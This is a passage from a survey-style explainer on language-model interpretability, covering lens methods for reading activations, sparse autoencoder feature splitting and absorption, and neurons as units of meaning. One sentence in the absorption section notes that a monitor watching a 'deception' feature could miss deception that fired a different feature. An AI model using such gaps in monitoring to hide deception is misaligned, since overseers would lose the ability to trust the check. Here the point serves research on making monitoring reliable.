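A ranked list could be accurate and still be unrelated to how the model reaches its answer. To test this, the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" ranked high in the lens. They then swapped the amounts of "Soccer" and "Rugby" in the activation and left everything else unchanged. For example, 3 units along the "Soccer" vector and 0 along the "Rugby" vector would become 0 and 3. After the swap, the model answered "Rugby".

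Another experiment distinguishes being ready to say a word from being about to say it. The researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and added the J-lens vector for "lightning" while the model read the message. The model named lightning when it reported the thought, but the word didn't appear earlier in its reply.

The lens also picks up intermediate steps that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal as a spider. Swapping "spider" for "ant" inside the model changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 such two-step questions, swaps produced the predicted answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

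Swapping the intermediate word takes effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer. This is evidence against the objection that the "spider" vector might already contain some of "8", so that the swap changes the answer directly. If that were the case, both swaps should work at the same depth.

A single swap can also affect several kinds of question. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language and continent. The swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 trials with countries, but in none of 48 with numbers. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that the model either handles small numbers elsewhere or represents them along directions that don't match the number tokens. The second explanation would fit the periodic and rough-size features that other researchers have found in models doing arithmetic.

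### A small share of the activity

The J-lens has more vectors than an activation has dimensions, so almost any activation could be written as a combination of them. The researchers therefore define the J-space as the activations that are sums of positive amounts of only a few J-lens vectors, usually 25 at most. In the middle layers, about 25 vectors are typically active at once, and together they explain at most 10% of the variance, far less than the free-text descriptions from natural language autoencoders do.

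That small share has a large effect on what the model can report. For each concept, the researchers averaged the model's activations when it was asked about that concept and subtracted the average for other concepts. They split the result into a J-space part, which contained 6 to 7% of the variance, and the remainder. They then repeated the "Soccer" experiment with each part, scaled to equal strength. The new item reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials with the J-space part and 5% with the remainder. The pure J-lens vectors had achieved 88%. When the researchers stopped the remainder from influencing the J-space in later layers, its success rate fell from 5% to zero.

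The connections between the model's parts may help explain this. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), far more components read from and write to J-space directions than ordinary directions, about a hundred times as many in some parts of the network.

The researchers also removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every position across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to produce, and then tested the model on fourteen tasks. It still classified sentiment, judged whether sentences were grammatical, answered multiple-choice questions and found answers in a passage about as well as before. With the widest removal, its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, and it summarized, translated and wrote sonnets much worse than the intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Performance on math problems fell less when the model could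 write out its steps, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

A word can also appear in the lens without affecting the task. When the model was given a Spanish passage, "Spanish" was in its J-space whether it was naming the language or continuing the text. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" made it name French as the language and Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. *J-Space*, an explainer on the AI platform Hugging Face, suggests that the model has at least two routes for using the same fact, and that the swap disrupts only the one used for reports and flexible reasoning.

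### Counting without number words

The line-breaking task is the clearest case of a model using a quantity whose number word doesn't appear in the lens. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages with lines of a fixed width and asked it to do three things. The table shows the results for one passage.

| Task | Number words in the lens | Result | After swapping forties for sixties |
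|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | none | breaks the line in about the right place | no change |
| State the line width | at 20 positions | "46" | "65" |
| Give the first letter of the width | at more than 20 positions | "F" | "S" |

The pattern held across eleven passages. The model needs the width in all three tasks but uses number words only when it has to state the width or do something further with it.

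The model's vocabulary has tokens for writing 46, so a missing word can't be the explanation. The line-breaking computation seems to use a different representation, perhaps like the curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the model converts it into number words when a question requires them. The conversion is not exact. When the researchers told the model to count characters silently, the lens showed "forty" at the end of a 40-character line, but also 39, 41, 43, "fifty" and "thirty". In Opus 4.5, the top-ranked number was right 14% to 56% of the time, depending on the wording of the instruction.

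The same gap appears with past tense. The researchers built a probe for it and removed the probe's J-space part. Past-tense sentences still raised the probe's reading by about six standard deviations, while the word "past" stayed far down the lens's list. Much of what a model computes therefore has no ready word in its vocabulary, or has one that the computation doesn't use, so a model may still be counting when no number appears in the lens.

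### When the lens itself falls short

The J-lens gives mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network. Either those layers contain nothing the model could put into words, or the lens can't read them. Blank, Bhatia and Nanda (2026) found in *R-lens: Making J-lens More Faithful on Early Layers* that the lens causes at least some of the noise. Their R-lens treats certain nonlinear parts of the network as constant when calculating the Jacobian, so that fewer errors build up across layers. On a question about the country where sushi originated, the R-lens finds "Japan" at layer 2, while the J-lens doesn't find it until layer 14. Removing the R-lens directions also usually harms the model's answers more than removing the J-lens directions, which suggests that the earlier readings are real.

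The R-lens had no advantage on the smallest models tested, and the J-lens may not suit small, old models. In *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, the logit lens did better than the J-lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium.

Nanda and colleagues repeated many of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, a newer open model. They confirmed the main findings but not the results on poetry and arithmetic, possibly because of their own errors or the model's weaker abilities. On two-step questions, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate word, so those results don't show that the model reasons through the intermediate step. Nanda expects the lens to miss concepts and give many false positives, and recommends it more for suggesting explanations than for confirming them.

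What the lens can show also depends on how the vocabulary divides text into tokens. Many models split numbers into separate digits, so a model might represent twenty-two as a single concept but have no single token for it. Qwen's vocabulary has single Chinese tokens for whole phrases, including 是什么意思 ("what does it mean"). Nanda and colleagues found this token and similar ones active on ambiguous text such as crossword clues and lines of poetry. When they pushed the activations away from these tokens, the model recognized puns and wordplay less often. This preliminary finding suggests that other models could have the same category but no token that would reveal it.

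### "Black" and "black hole"

Some familiar concepts take more than one token. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, gave Llama 3.1 8B a description of the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The answer is "event horizon", and the unstated intermediate concept is "black hole". The J-lens ranks "black" eighth, but "black" could also be the start of "black coffee". Adding the vectors for "black" and "hole" doesn't solve this, because "hole black" would have the same sum.

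Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues had already tried a remedy called the template lens. They listed about 12,700 common words and had Claude write passages that lead up to each one without using it. They then used the average activation just before each word would appear to calculate a direction that distinguishes that word from the others. This lens shows "blackmail" where the J-lens shows only "black". But someone has to draw up the list in advance, and each entry takes a few hundred runs of the model.

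Gong and colleagues introduced Concept Lens, which produces candidates for each prompt as needed. It works in two stages.

- **Propose.** The method takes tokens from the J-lens ranking as possible first words. It shows the model the original prompt and one of these tokens, and has it complete the concept. "Black" might lead to "black hole".
- **Score.** The method puts each candidate into a fixed text that asks the model to remember the concept and then states that Paris is the capital of France. It averages the activations over the sentence about Paris and subtracts what is normally there, which leaves a direction for the concept. Candidates whose directions agree best with the original activation rank highest, in one list with the ordinary tokens.

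The second stage matters because the model sees the prompt while proposing candidates, so it could guess "black hole" from the description alone. The score doesn't depend on how likely the model was to propose a candidate. When the researchers kept the same candidates but used the activation from a different prompt, the ranking shifted toward the new prompt's concept.

The researchers also tested the scoring directions on words whose correct direction they already knew. They split 500 single-token words into two tokens each, such as "air" and "port" for "airport". The direction calculated from the pieces matched the original word's J-lens vector best in 98.0 to 99.8% of cases. Using only the first piece or averaging the two succeeded in at most 66.8% of cases.

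### Finding the right candidate

The main test used 2,400 prompts like the one about black holes, each with an unstated concept of two to four tokens. A prompt counted as a success if the concept ranked in the top ten at any of the middle layers chosen for that model. Across five models, Concept Lens succeeded on 36.6% of prompts with the J-lens and 54.5% with the R-lens. A template lens with a predefined list of 38,400 concepts succeeded on 21.7%.

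The table shows how often each version proposed the right concept, how often it ranked that concept in the top ten, and how often it did so when the researchers added the right concept to the candidates.

| Model | J-lens: proposed | J-lens: top ten | J-lens: top ten if supplied | R-lens: proposed | R-lens: top ten | R-lens: top ten if supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.2% | 44.3% | 91.9% | 63.6% | 61.9% | 95.9% |
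| Gemma 3 12B | 40.4% | 37.4% | 90.9% | 60.8% | 52.6% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3 14B | 41.6% | 31.5% | 98.8% | 65.6% | 55.7% | 90.5% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 30.1% | 23.1% | 80.2% | 43.0% | 40.3% | 90.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.4% | 46.5% | 83.3% | 75.5% | 61.8% | 81.8% |

Success ranges from 80.2 to 98.8% when the right concept is supplied, but from 23.1 to 61.9% when the method has to find the concept itself. The method can't rank a concept it never proposed, so the share of right concepts it proposes sets an upper limit on success. Averaged over the five models, the J-lens version proposed 43.5% of the right concepts and ranked 36.6% in the top ten, or about five out of six of those it proposed. Most failures therefore occurred because the right concept was not among the candidates.

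The predefined list has the same problem, but worse. Although it was three times the size of the researchers' original list, it contained only 25.7% of the concepts in the test, so better scoring could not have raised its success rate above 25.7%.

Concept Lens's coverage depends on finding a concept's first token. Given the right first token and the prompt, the models completed the concept correctly 89.9% of the time. But the method can work well with one wording of a prompt and fail almost completely with another, even when the concept and answer are the same. When the researchers reworded 1,518 of the prompts as questions, Qwen3 14B had the right first token in its J-lens top ten for only 3.5% of them, and the full method succeeded on 0.26%, compared with 56.3% for Gemma 3 12B.

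To check that the concepts affect the answers, Gong and colleagues replaced one concept's direction with the direction of another concept from a matching prompt. The other prompt's answer then appeared in the top ten in 27.6 to 60.9% of trials, compared with 1.7 to 4.8% for random directions. Concept Lens can also reveal differences that don't appear in the final answer. Llama 3.1 8B answered "Noor is the youngest" to both a consistent puzzle and a contradictory one, but Concept Lens showed "contradiction between the statements" only for the contradictory one.

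A low success rate may mean that the model didn't represent the expected concept, rather than that the lens failed to read it. The researchers know which concept a person would use to get from the description to the answer, but a model may get from "gravity strong enough to trap light" to "event horizon" without representing "black hole" at all.

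## Are learned features fixed, indivisible categories?

A model would be simpler to translate if it had one definite set of features, each with one label. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues conjectured that such a set exists and that a sparse autoencoder with a dictionary of unlimited size would find it. A smaller dictionary would then summarize the same features in broader categories, so its exact size wouldn't matter much.

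Leask and colleagues call the features in a set canonical units if the set is unique (it has no alternative versions), complete (it includes every feature needed to explain the model) and atomic (none of its features divides into smaller ones). If canonical units exist, researchers could in principle finish a concept vocabulary.

### One base64 feature becomes three

The dictionaries that Bricken and colleagues trained show a typical case of feature splitting with base64, a way of writing computer data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The dictionary with 512 entries has a single base64 entry, which seems active on every token of such strings. The one with 4,096 entries has three, and the one with 16,384 has many more.

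Two of the three entries are easy to label, because one responds mainly to letters and the other to digits. They predict nearly the same next tokens, except that the digit entry gives much less weight to further digits. Bricken and colleagues think this is because the tokenizer would have merged two neighboring digits into one token. The third entry had no obvious rule until the researchers decoded the strings it responds to and found ordinary text. One such token, "ICAgICAg", decodes to six spaces.

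Here, splitting revealed distinctions that the label "base64" hides and that affect the model's predictions. That fits the idea of a small dictionary as a summary. But Bricken and colleagues found that features can also merge when the dictionary grows. Merging is harder to explain, because a narrow category should fall inside only one broad category.

### Stitching dictionaries together

A larger dictionary could contain new information or just restate the smaller one in more detail. Leask and colleagues distinguish these cases with a method they call stitching, in which they add an entry from the larger dictionary to the smaller one and check whether the reconstruction improves.

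Suppose a small dictionary has the entry (1, 0) but nothing for the second dimension, so it rebuilds the activation (4, 1) as (4, 0), with a squared error of 1. Adding the entry (0, 1) with a strength of 1 makes the reconstruction exact. Adding a second copy of (1, 0) with a strength of 4 instead counts the first dimension twice, which changes the reconstruction to (8, 0) and raises the error to 17. Whether an added entry lowers or raises the error therefore shows whether it is new or overlaps with what the dictionary already had.

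The researchers compared eight dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 entries, and two for Gemma 2 2B. Testing every combination of entries would have taken too long, so they used a shortcut based on cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. For GPT-2, they counted an entry as new if its similarity to every entry in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7.

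By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 entries in one dictionary were new compared with a dictionary half its size. One of the new entries responds to the phrase "make sure", and its closest matches in the smaller dictionary have a similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller dictionary also reconstructs activations noticeably worse on this phrase, so it seems to lack the feature altogether.

Stitching shows that small dictionaries are incomplete, but it can't show that every dictionary must be. The overlapping entries are a bigger problem for the idea of canonical units. Many could replace a similar entry in the smaller dictionary, as expected from splitting, but some closely matched several of its entries at once, which suggests that they were combinations.

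### Taking "Einstein" apart

Leask and colleagues looked for combinations directly by training a second sparse autoencoder, which they call a meta-SAE, on the dictionary of a first. The first dictionary contained 49,152 directions from GPT-2, and the meta-SAE was trained to rebuild each one as a sum of a few entries from a new dictionary of 2,304.

The dictionary feature for Albert Einstein breaks down into meta-entries for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The one for rugby breaks down into sports, sports leagues, Ireland and words starting with R. The parts aren't always what a person would choose. The feature for the Android operating system includes mobile phones and operating systems, but also Californian cities.

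On average, each feature uses four meta-entries, and together the meta-entries explain 55.47% of the variance in the dictionary's directions. The researchers also gave a language model descriptions of a feature's meta-entries and asked which of five features they belonged to. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. However, the four wrong options were random features, so the model could often have found the right one from a general theme such as science.

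The meta-entries closely resemble the entries of an ordinary dictionary of about the same size. When the researchers replaced each meta-entry with its nearest match from such a dictionary, the reconstruction got only slightly worse. Some entries in large dictionaries therefore seem to combine features that smaller dictionaries list separately.

This is good evidence against treating every entry in a large dictionary as indivisible, but it doesn't show that the model assembles Einstein from these parts. They leave nearly 45% of the variance unexplained, and some of that may be specific to Einstein. Bricken and colleagues point out that features with similar effects on a model's predictions should have similar directions. "Einstein" and "scientist" both make words about physics more likely, so their directions could be close even if the model never builds one from the other.

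Leask and colleagues studied only two models and did not study very large dictionaries. They remain unsure whether canonical units exist, and advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and use whichever suits the task.

### Why "blue square" costs less than "blue" and "square"

As the earlier example of colored shapes showed, the sparsity penalty favors single entries for combinations. Suppose a model represents "blue" and "square" along perpendicular directions of length 1, and the activation for a blue square is their sum. A dictionary with separate entries for "blue" and "square" rebuilds this activation exactly with a strength of 1 for each, so the sparsity penalty is 2λ. A single entry for "blue square" points halfway between the two directions. If it also has length 1, a common rule in training, it needs a strength of √2, so the penalty is only about 1.41λ.

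Both reconstructions are perfect, but the combined entry has the lower loss because the loss penalizes every entry used to describe an activation and doesn't penalize the size of the dictionary. This is true even if color and shape are independent and the combination adds no information beyond its parts.

The dictionary's size limits how many combinations it can hold. With 100 colors and 100 shapes, listing each color and shape separately takes 200 entries, while listing every combination takes 10,000. A larger dictionary removes this limit, so it may contain fewer atomic features.

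But some combinations are real categories for the model, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku's feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. Neither digit alone determines the last digit of the sum, so a dictionary that listed only the separate digits would miss a step in the calculation. To tell whether "blue square" is a category or a byproduct of the penalty, researchers have to test whether the model does anything with blue squares that it doesn't do with blue things and squares separately.

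### A label with unexpected exceptions

Splitting is fairly harmless when the boundary between the new entries is easy to state. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B with one entry for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for an uppercase "L". Anyone who wants a detector for the letter can use both entries.

They also found a more serious problem in another of these dictionaries. One entry responds to words starting with S, and most examples would support that label, but it is inactive on the word "short". A separate entry for "short" contains part of the direction for "starts with S". That part is only about a fifth as large as in the general entry, but the "short" entry activates about five times as strongly on this word as the general entry does on other S words, so it supplies about the same amount of "starts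 with S".

To check that this affects the model's output, the researchers asked the model to name the first letter of "short" and removed the "short" entry's contribution, which sharply reduced the model's preference for S. When they first took the "starts with S" part out of the entry, removing the rest had no significant effect. The specific "short" entry was supplying the first-letter information in place of the general "starts with S" entry, which is called feature absorption.

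The sparsity penalty also causes this. Chanin and colleagues built artificial activations from four known features. One was active 25% of the time, and another was active 5% of the time and only when the first was, just as every occurrence of "short" is also a word starting with S. If each of these two features has its own entry of length 1, the average total strength is 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30. If the specific entry also covers the general feature, the general entry is needed only 20% of the time, and the average falls to 0.20 + 0.05 × √2, or about 0.27. Both arrangements reconstruct the activations exactly, but the second has a lower penalty.

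The trained autoencoder did learn the absorbed version, but it recovered all four features perfectly when they occurred independently. Unlike the combinations of color and shape, absorption doesn't require extra entries, so limiting the dictionary's size doesn't prevent it.

Absorption makes labels less reliable, and ordinary checks can miss the problem. Researchers usually label an entry by reading passages where it is active, so they never see that it fails to activate on "short". If the label were "deception" instead of "starts with S", someone monitoring the entry could wrongly conclude that a model wasn't being deceptive when the deception had activated a different entry.

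Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their count is probably too low because it includes only cases where the general entry is completely inactive and a single other entry has most of the effect in its place.

None of the dictionaries identified first letters as well as a linear probe trained for the purpose. The probe's success shows that the information is available along one direction, even though the dictionary divides it up badly. Absorption is therefore evidence against using dictionaries to find fixed categories, but not against the model having such categories.

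### Would another dictionary have the same features?

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) cites earlier studies in which dictionaries trained on the same activations, differing only in their random starting points, learned substantially different features. This suggests that dictionary features are not unique. The paper also finds that the features that recur across training runs carry most of the information needed to rebuild activations and make predictions. Those that don't recur mostly respond to rare, superficial patterns in the text.

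Some dictionaries are more consistent than this. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) compares dictionaries of different sizes for a transformer trained on molecules. In the first layer, more than 80% of the entries in one dictionary have a close match (similarity above 0.9) in another twice the size. The first layer was the most stable, so early features may be better defined than later ones.

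Some ambiguity would remain even with perfect training. If two features always occur together, one combined entry reconstructs the activations as well as two separate ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that no method based only on reconstruction can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

Training may also stop well short of the best dictionary. Alexis D. (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, used artificial activations with known features to test when sparse autoencoders recover the features and when they merge them. In 200 training runs, the autoencoders did neither. Their reconstructions were nearly perfect, but the closest learned directions typically had a similarity of only 0.5 to 0.7 to the true ones, and far more entries were active than there were true features. These runs didn't reach the dictionary that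 would score best under the sparsity penalty.

### The case for neurons

Dictionaries fall short on all three properties. Neurons have two of them automatically, at least within the MLP layers. A model's architecture gives everyone the same list of neurons, and together the neurons account for everything these layers compute. An MLP layer applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so rotating the neurons would change the model's behavior, unlike rotating the residual stream. The open question is whether each neuron represents one thing.

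Theory gives a reason to doubt that learned features are fixed, indivisible categories. Bricken and colleagues imagine a model with a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common features that each predict a different next token. If the neuron is on for only one feature, the model predicts that token perfectly and guesses among three the rest of the time, so its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for two features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training would therefore favor the neuron that responds to two features, even though it is harder to label.

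Real neurons have turned out to be more useful than this suggests. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits, small sets of units that account for a particular behavior. They gave Llama 3.1 8B phrases such as "The athlete that the managers" and measured how much more likely it was to continue with "like" than with "likes". They then set every neuron outside the circuit to its average value and checked whether the difference remained.

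About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the preference almost perfectly, which is close to the number of dictionary features needed. Earlier comparisons made neurons look much worse because they used the output of the MLP layer, where the contributions of different neurons are mixed together. Circuits built from those outputs were about 100 times as large. A better method of estimating each neuron's importance eliminated the remaining difference.

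The same team traced how the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 important neurons and picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. These fell into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". When the team suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of a different state. In most of 50 such questions, changing one neuron in the "say a capital" group made the model answer with the state instead of its capital. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

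*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), by Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, makes a much broader claim. It estimates that in Qwen3-32B about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so positive and negative activations count separately.

Cammarata argues that many of the seemingly unrelated things a neuron detects developed from one another. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". On this view, a list of what activates the neuron looks arbitrary only because it omits how the neuron came to respond to each item.

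Cammarata also blames poor architecture for the messy neurons in older image networks. After ordinary design improvements to one such network, 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, up from almost none. This could explain why *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* finds that neurons explain AlexNet, an early image network, less completely and less clearly than principal components do.

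The 90% figure comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata says it depends on what counts as one job and how weak an activation must be to be ignored. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. A person could call that one broad job or several narrow ones.

A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested how much weak activations matter. It used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many groups of neurons. Removing the weakest 92.2% of activations in the selected groups raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either a single role or one that was far more important than the rest. Short descriptions distinguished passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, although random text is an easy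 comparison. The researchers agree that some neurons have unrelated roles.

Even a small share of a model's neurons can be a large number. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9% or less. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if every neuron had a perfect label, a complete description of one token would be too long for anyone to read. This result doesn't contradict the 90% estimate, which concerns how many jobs each neuron has and which inneratom-ai hasn't yet tested.

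### Is a clean neuron a human category?

Most of these judgments depend on what activates a neuron. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic, instead examined what neurons contribute to the output. A neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream, and the study used the J-lens to read this vector as words. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

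One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B contributes "John" to the output both when the prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, the neuron mixes computer security with the New Testament, but it has the same simple effect on the output in both cases. The neuron's automatic description, which is based on when the neuron is active, doesn't mention "John".

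A short label predicts the neuron's effect, but people group a hacking tool with an evangelist only when they are thinking about names. The category makes sense for a system that has to produce the next word. Someone who looks only for topics would call the neuron meaningless, while looking only at its output would miss that it helps to recall two separate facts.

Neurons that do match familiar concepts aren't necessarily indivisible either. Cammarata trained versions of an image network across a 300-fold range of sizes. In a small network, one neuron covers many kinds of car, while a larger network has separate neurons for specific kinds. This looks a lot like feature splitting, except that it happens when the model grows instead of the dictionary. Both "car" and the narrower categories are human concepts, so we can't tell from readable labels which is the fundamental unit. A continuous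 quantity such as the character count may not have a fundamental unit.

Neurons also vary between models. Bricken and colleagues compared two one-layer transformers that differed only in their random starting points. They matched each neuron in one model to the neuron in the other with the most similar activity, then did the same for dictionary features. The median correlation was 0.46 for neurons and 0.72 for dictionary features. The dictionary features were therefore more consistent between these two models than the neurons were, though the comparison covers only one-layer models.

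In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons to detect harmful text, based on what activates them and what they contribute to the output. The neurons generally did better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on examples that people had labeled. Those labels define which texts people count as harmful. The neurons' boundaries don't match this human category because they come from what helped the model predict text.

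## Does a faithful translation need an ever-growing vocabulary?

If dictionary entries can keep dividing, a translator can always make a description more exact, but may need more words to do so. There are two reasons to expect this. First, quantities such as the character count vary continuously, so any list of labels leaves gaps. Second, separate properties occur together, and the number of combinations rises much faster than the number of properties. The strength of both arguments depends on whether a label can include an amount, as in "60% spring, 40% summer", or can only name a category.

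### Covering a circle with labels

Suppose a model represents the time of year as a point on a circle of radius 1, and a translator has N labels spaced evenly around it. If the translation gives only the nearest label, the worst case is a point halfway between two labels:

worst error ≈ π/N

Keeping the error below 0.01 takes about 314 labels, or nearly one for each day of the year.

Now suppose the translation can blend two neighboring labels in any proportion. A blend lies on the straight line between the two labels, and the circle bulges out from that line by at most 1 − cos(π/N):

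worst error ≈ π²/(2N²)

With blending, 23 labels are enough. Cutting the error to a tenth requires ten times as many labels without blending, but only about three times as many with it.

Some quantities lie on a surface instead of a curve. Colors, for example, vary in both hue and lightness. If every direction needs the same spacing as the circle, the number of labels is the circle's number squared for two dimensions and cubed for three. The table shows these numbers when the limit on the error applies to each direction separately.

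| Allowed error | Method | Curve | Two dimensions | Three dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | nearest label | 314 | 99,000 | 31 million |
| 0.01 | blending | 23 | 529 | 12,167 |
| 0.001 | nearest label | 3,142 | 9.9 million | 31 billion |
| 0.001 | blending | 71 | 5,041 | 357,911 |

A sparse autoencoder has even more freedom, because its strengths don't have to add up to 100%. Four entries, pointing up, down, left and right, can rebuild every point on the circle exactly. For example, a point at 30 degrees is 0.87 of "right" plus 0.5 of "up". This vocabulary never has to grow, but each description depends on two precise numbers, and the reader has to work out the date from them.

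### Growth by combination

In the example of colored shapes, the difference in vocabulary size grows as objects gain attributes. Suppose objects have five attributes (color, shape, size, texture and position) with ten values each. A vocabulary with a separate word for each value has 5 × 10 = 50 words, and describing an object takes five of them. A vocabulary with one word for every combination has 10⁵ = 100,000 words, and describing an object takes one. A sixth attribute would add 10 words to the first vocabulary and 900,000 to the second.

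A faithful vocabulary needs combined words only for particular combinations that the model does something special with, as in the earlier example of adding last digits. Otherwise, the 50 words are enough.

### What a larger dictionary gains

Leask and colleagues' comparison of eight GPT-2 dictionaries shows how much each increase in size helps. All eight describe the same layer, and they trained each one on 300 million tokens.

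| Dictionary entries | Entries active per token | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

Each doubling of the dictionary reduces the error, but by less and less, from 18% for the first doubling to 6% for the last. If every further doubling also cut the error by 6%, halving it again would take about 12 more doublings, or a dictionary of some 400 million entries. That projection is rough, and the largest dictionaries might have done better with more training.

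*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar pattern in embeddings, which are vectors that summarize a whole text, here the abstracts of more than 420,000 scientific papers. With the number of active entries held fixed, the error was proportional to the dictionary size raised to a power between −0.12 and −0.18. At that rate, halving the error would take a dictionary 47 to 320 times as large. The largest dictionary tested was less than five times the size of the smallest, so this is also an extrapolation.

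An error that follows a power law never reaches zero, which seems to support the case for endless growth. We can't tell from the curve, though, whether the additional entries describe new features or finer divisions of old ones.

### New features or finer tiles?

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) shows that both possibilities can produce a power law. In the first, a model has many simple features that are either present or absent, and some are far rarer than others. Each needs one dictionary entry, so a growing dictionary adds features from most to least common. In the second, a common feature lies on a curve or surface, and the growing dictionary divides it into smaller and smaller pieces.

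It may seem odd that training would favor tiles when four entries already rebuild a circle exactly. The reason is the sparsity penalty, which charges for total strength. If N evenly spaced entries rebuild every point on the circle exactly, the average total strength is

tan(π/N) / (π/N)

This is 1.27 for 4 entries, 1.05 for 8 and 1.006 for 24. The extra entries make the description cheaper but no more accurate.

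Michaud and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on a circle and found that the loss kept falling slightly until dozens of entries covered the circle. For some hollow spheres in higher dimensions, the loss could keep falling until there were at least 10,000 entries.

Tiling could waste many entries. In the researchers' model, the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α), and the loss on a tiled feature with n entries is proportional to n^−β. If β is smaller than α, adding tiles to common features can reduce the loss more than adding entries for rare features. In one simulation, the most common feature could be tiled and all the others were simple. A dictionary of 100 million entries covered only 3 million features, so about 97 million entries went to tiling the most common one.

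If every feature can be tiled, a dictionary of N entries covers a number of features proportional to N^((1+β)/(1+α)). When α is 0.5 and β is 0.05, a dictionary ten times as large covers only five times as many features.

However, tiling stopped early when the researchers varied the points' distance from the center, as would happen if a feature could be weak or strong. The loss then leveled off at about two entries per dimension, or four for a two-dimensional ring.

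The encoder's form probably explains this. An entry becomes active when its dot product with the activation passes a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.9 and the entry's direction has length 1. If the activation is at a distance of 1 from the center, the entry is active when the activation is within 26 degrees of the entry's direction. At a distance of 2, the range widens to 63 degrees, and at a distance of 0.5, the entry is never active. A single threshold therefore can't confine an entry to a narrow slice of the ring.

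Michaud and colleagues consider varying strength the more realistic case and probably the strongest argument against runaway tiling. They leave open what happens in real models because they don't know how common the true features are or what shapes they have.

Heavy tiling should leave many dictionary entries pointing in almost the same direction. The researchers found few such entries in dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. They found more in a dictionary for an image network, but those could be duplicates of the same entry.

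### Count features in dictionaries of different sizes

The character count is a good test case for runaway tiling because it lies on a curve and is present at nearly every token. Gurnee and colleagues compared the count features in dictionaries of three sizes for Claude 3.5 Haiku. In all three, the features covered very similar ranges of counts, which widened toward the end of the line, so the larger dictionaries did not divide the line more finely. The researchers call this division "in some sense canonical" and suggest that the start of the line gives the features a natural anchor.

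The count features did split in another way. Three features are active between roughly 20 and 45 characters into a line. One is active whatever the line width, another is more active on long lines, and the third is most active near the end of the line. The new entries combine the count with the line width rather than giving the count more precisely.

Some of these combinations may be real categories for the model. Being 40 characters into a 45-character line calls for a different prediction than being 40 characters into a 120-character line, and the model has to tell the two apart before it can break the line. The evidence covers only one quantity in one model, but in that case the vocabulary grew by combining features of the text rather than by dividing the quantity more finely.

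### How fine are the model's own distinctions?

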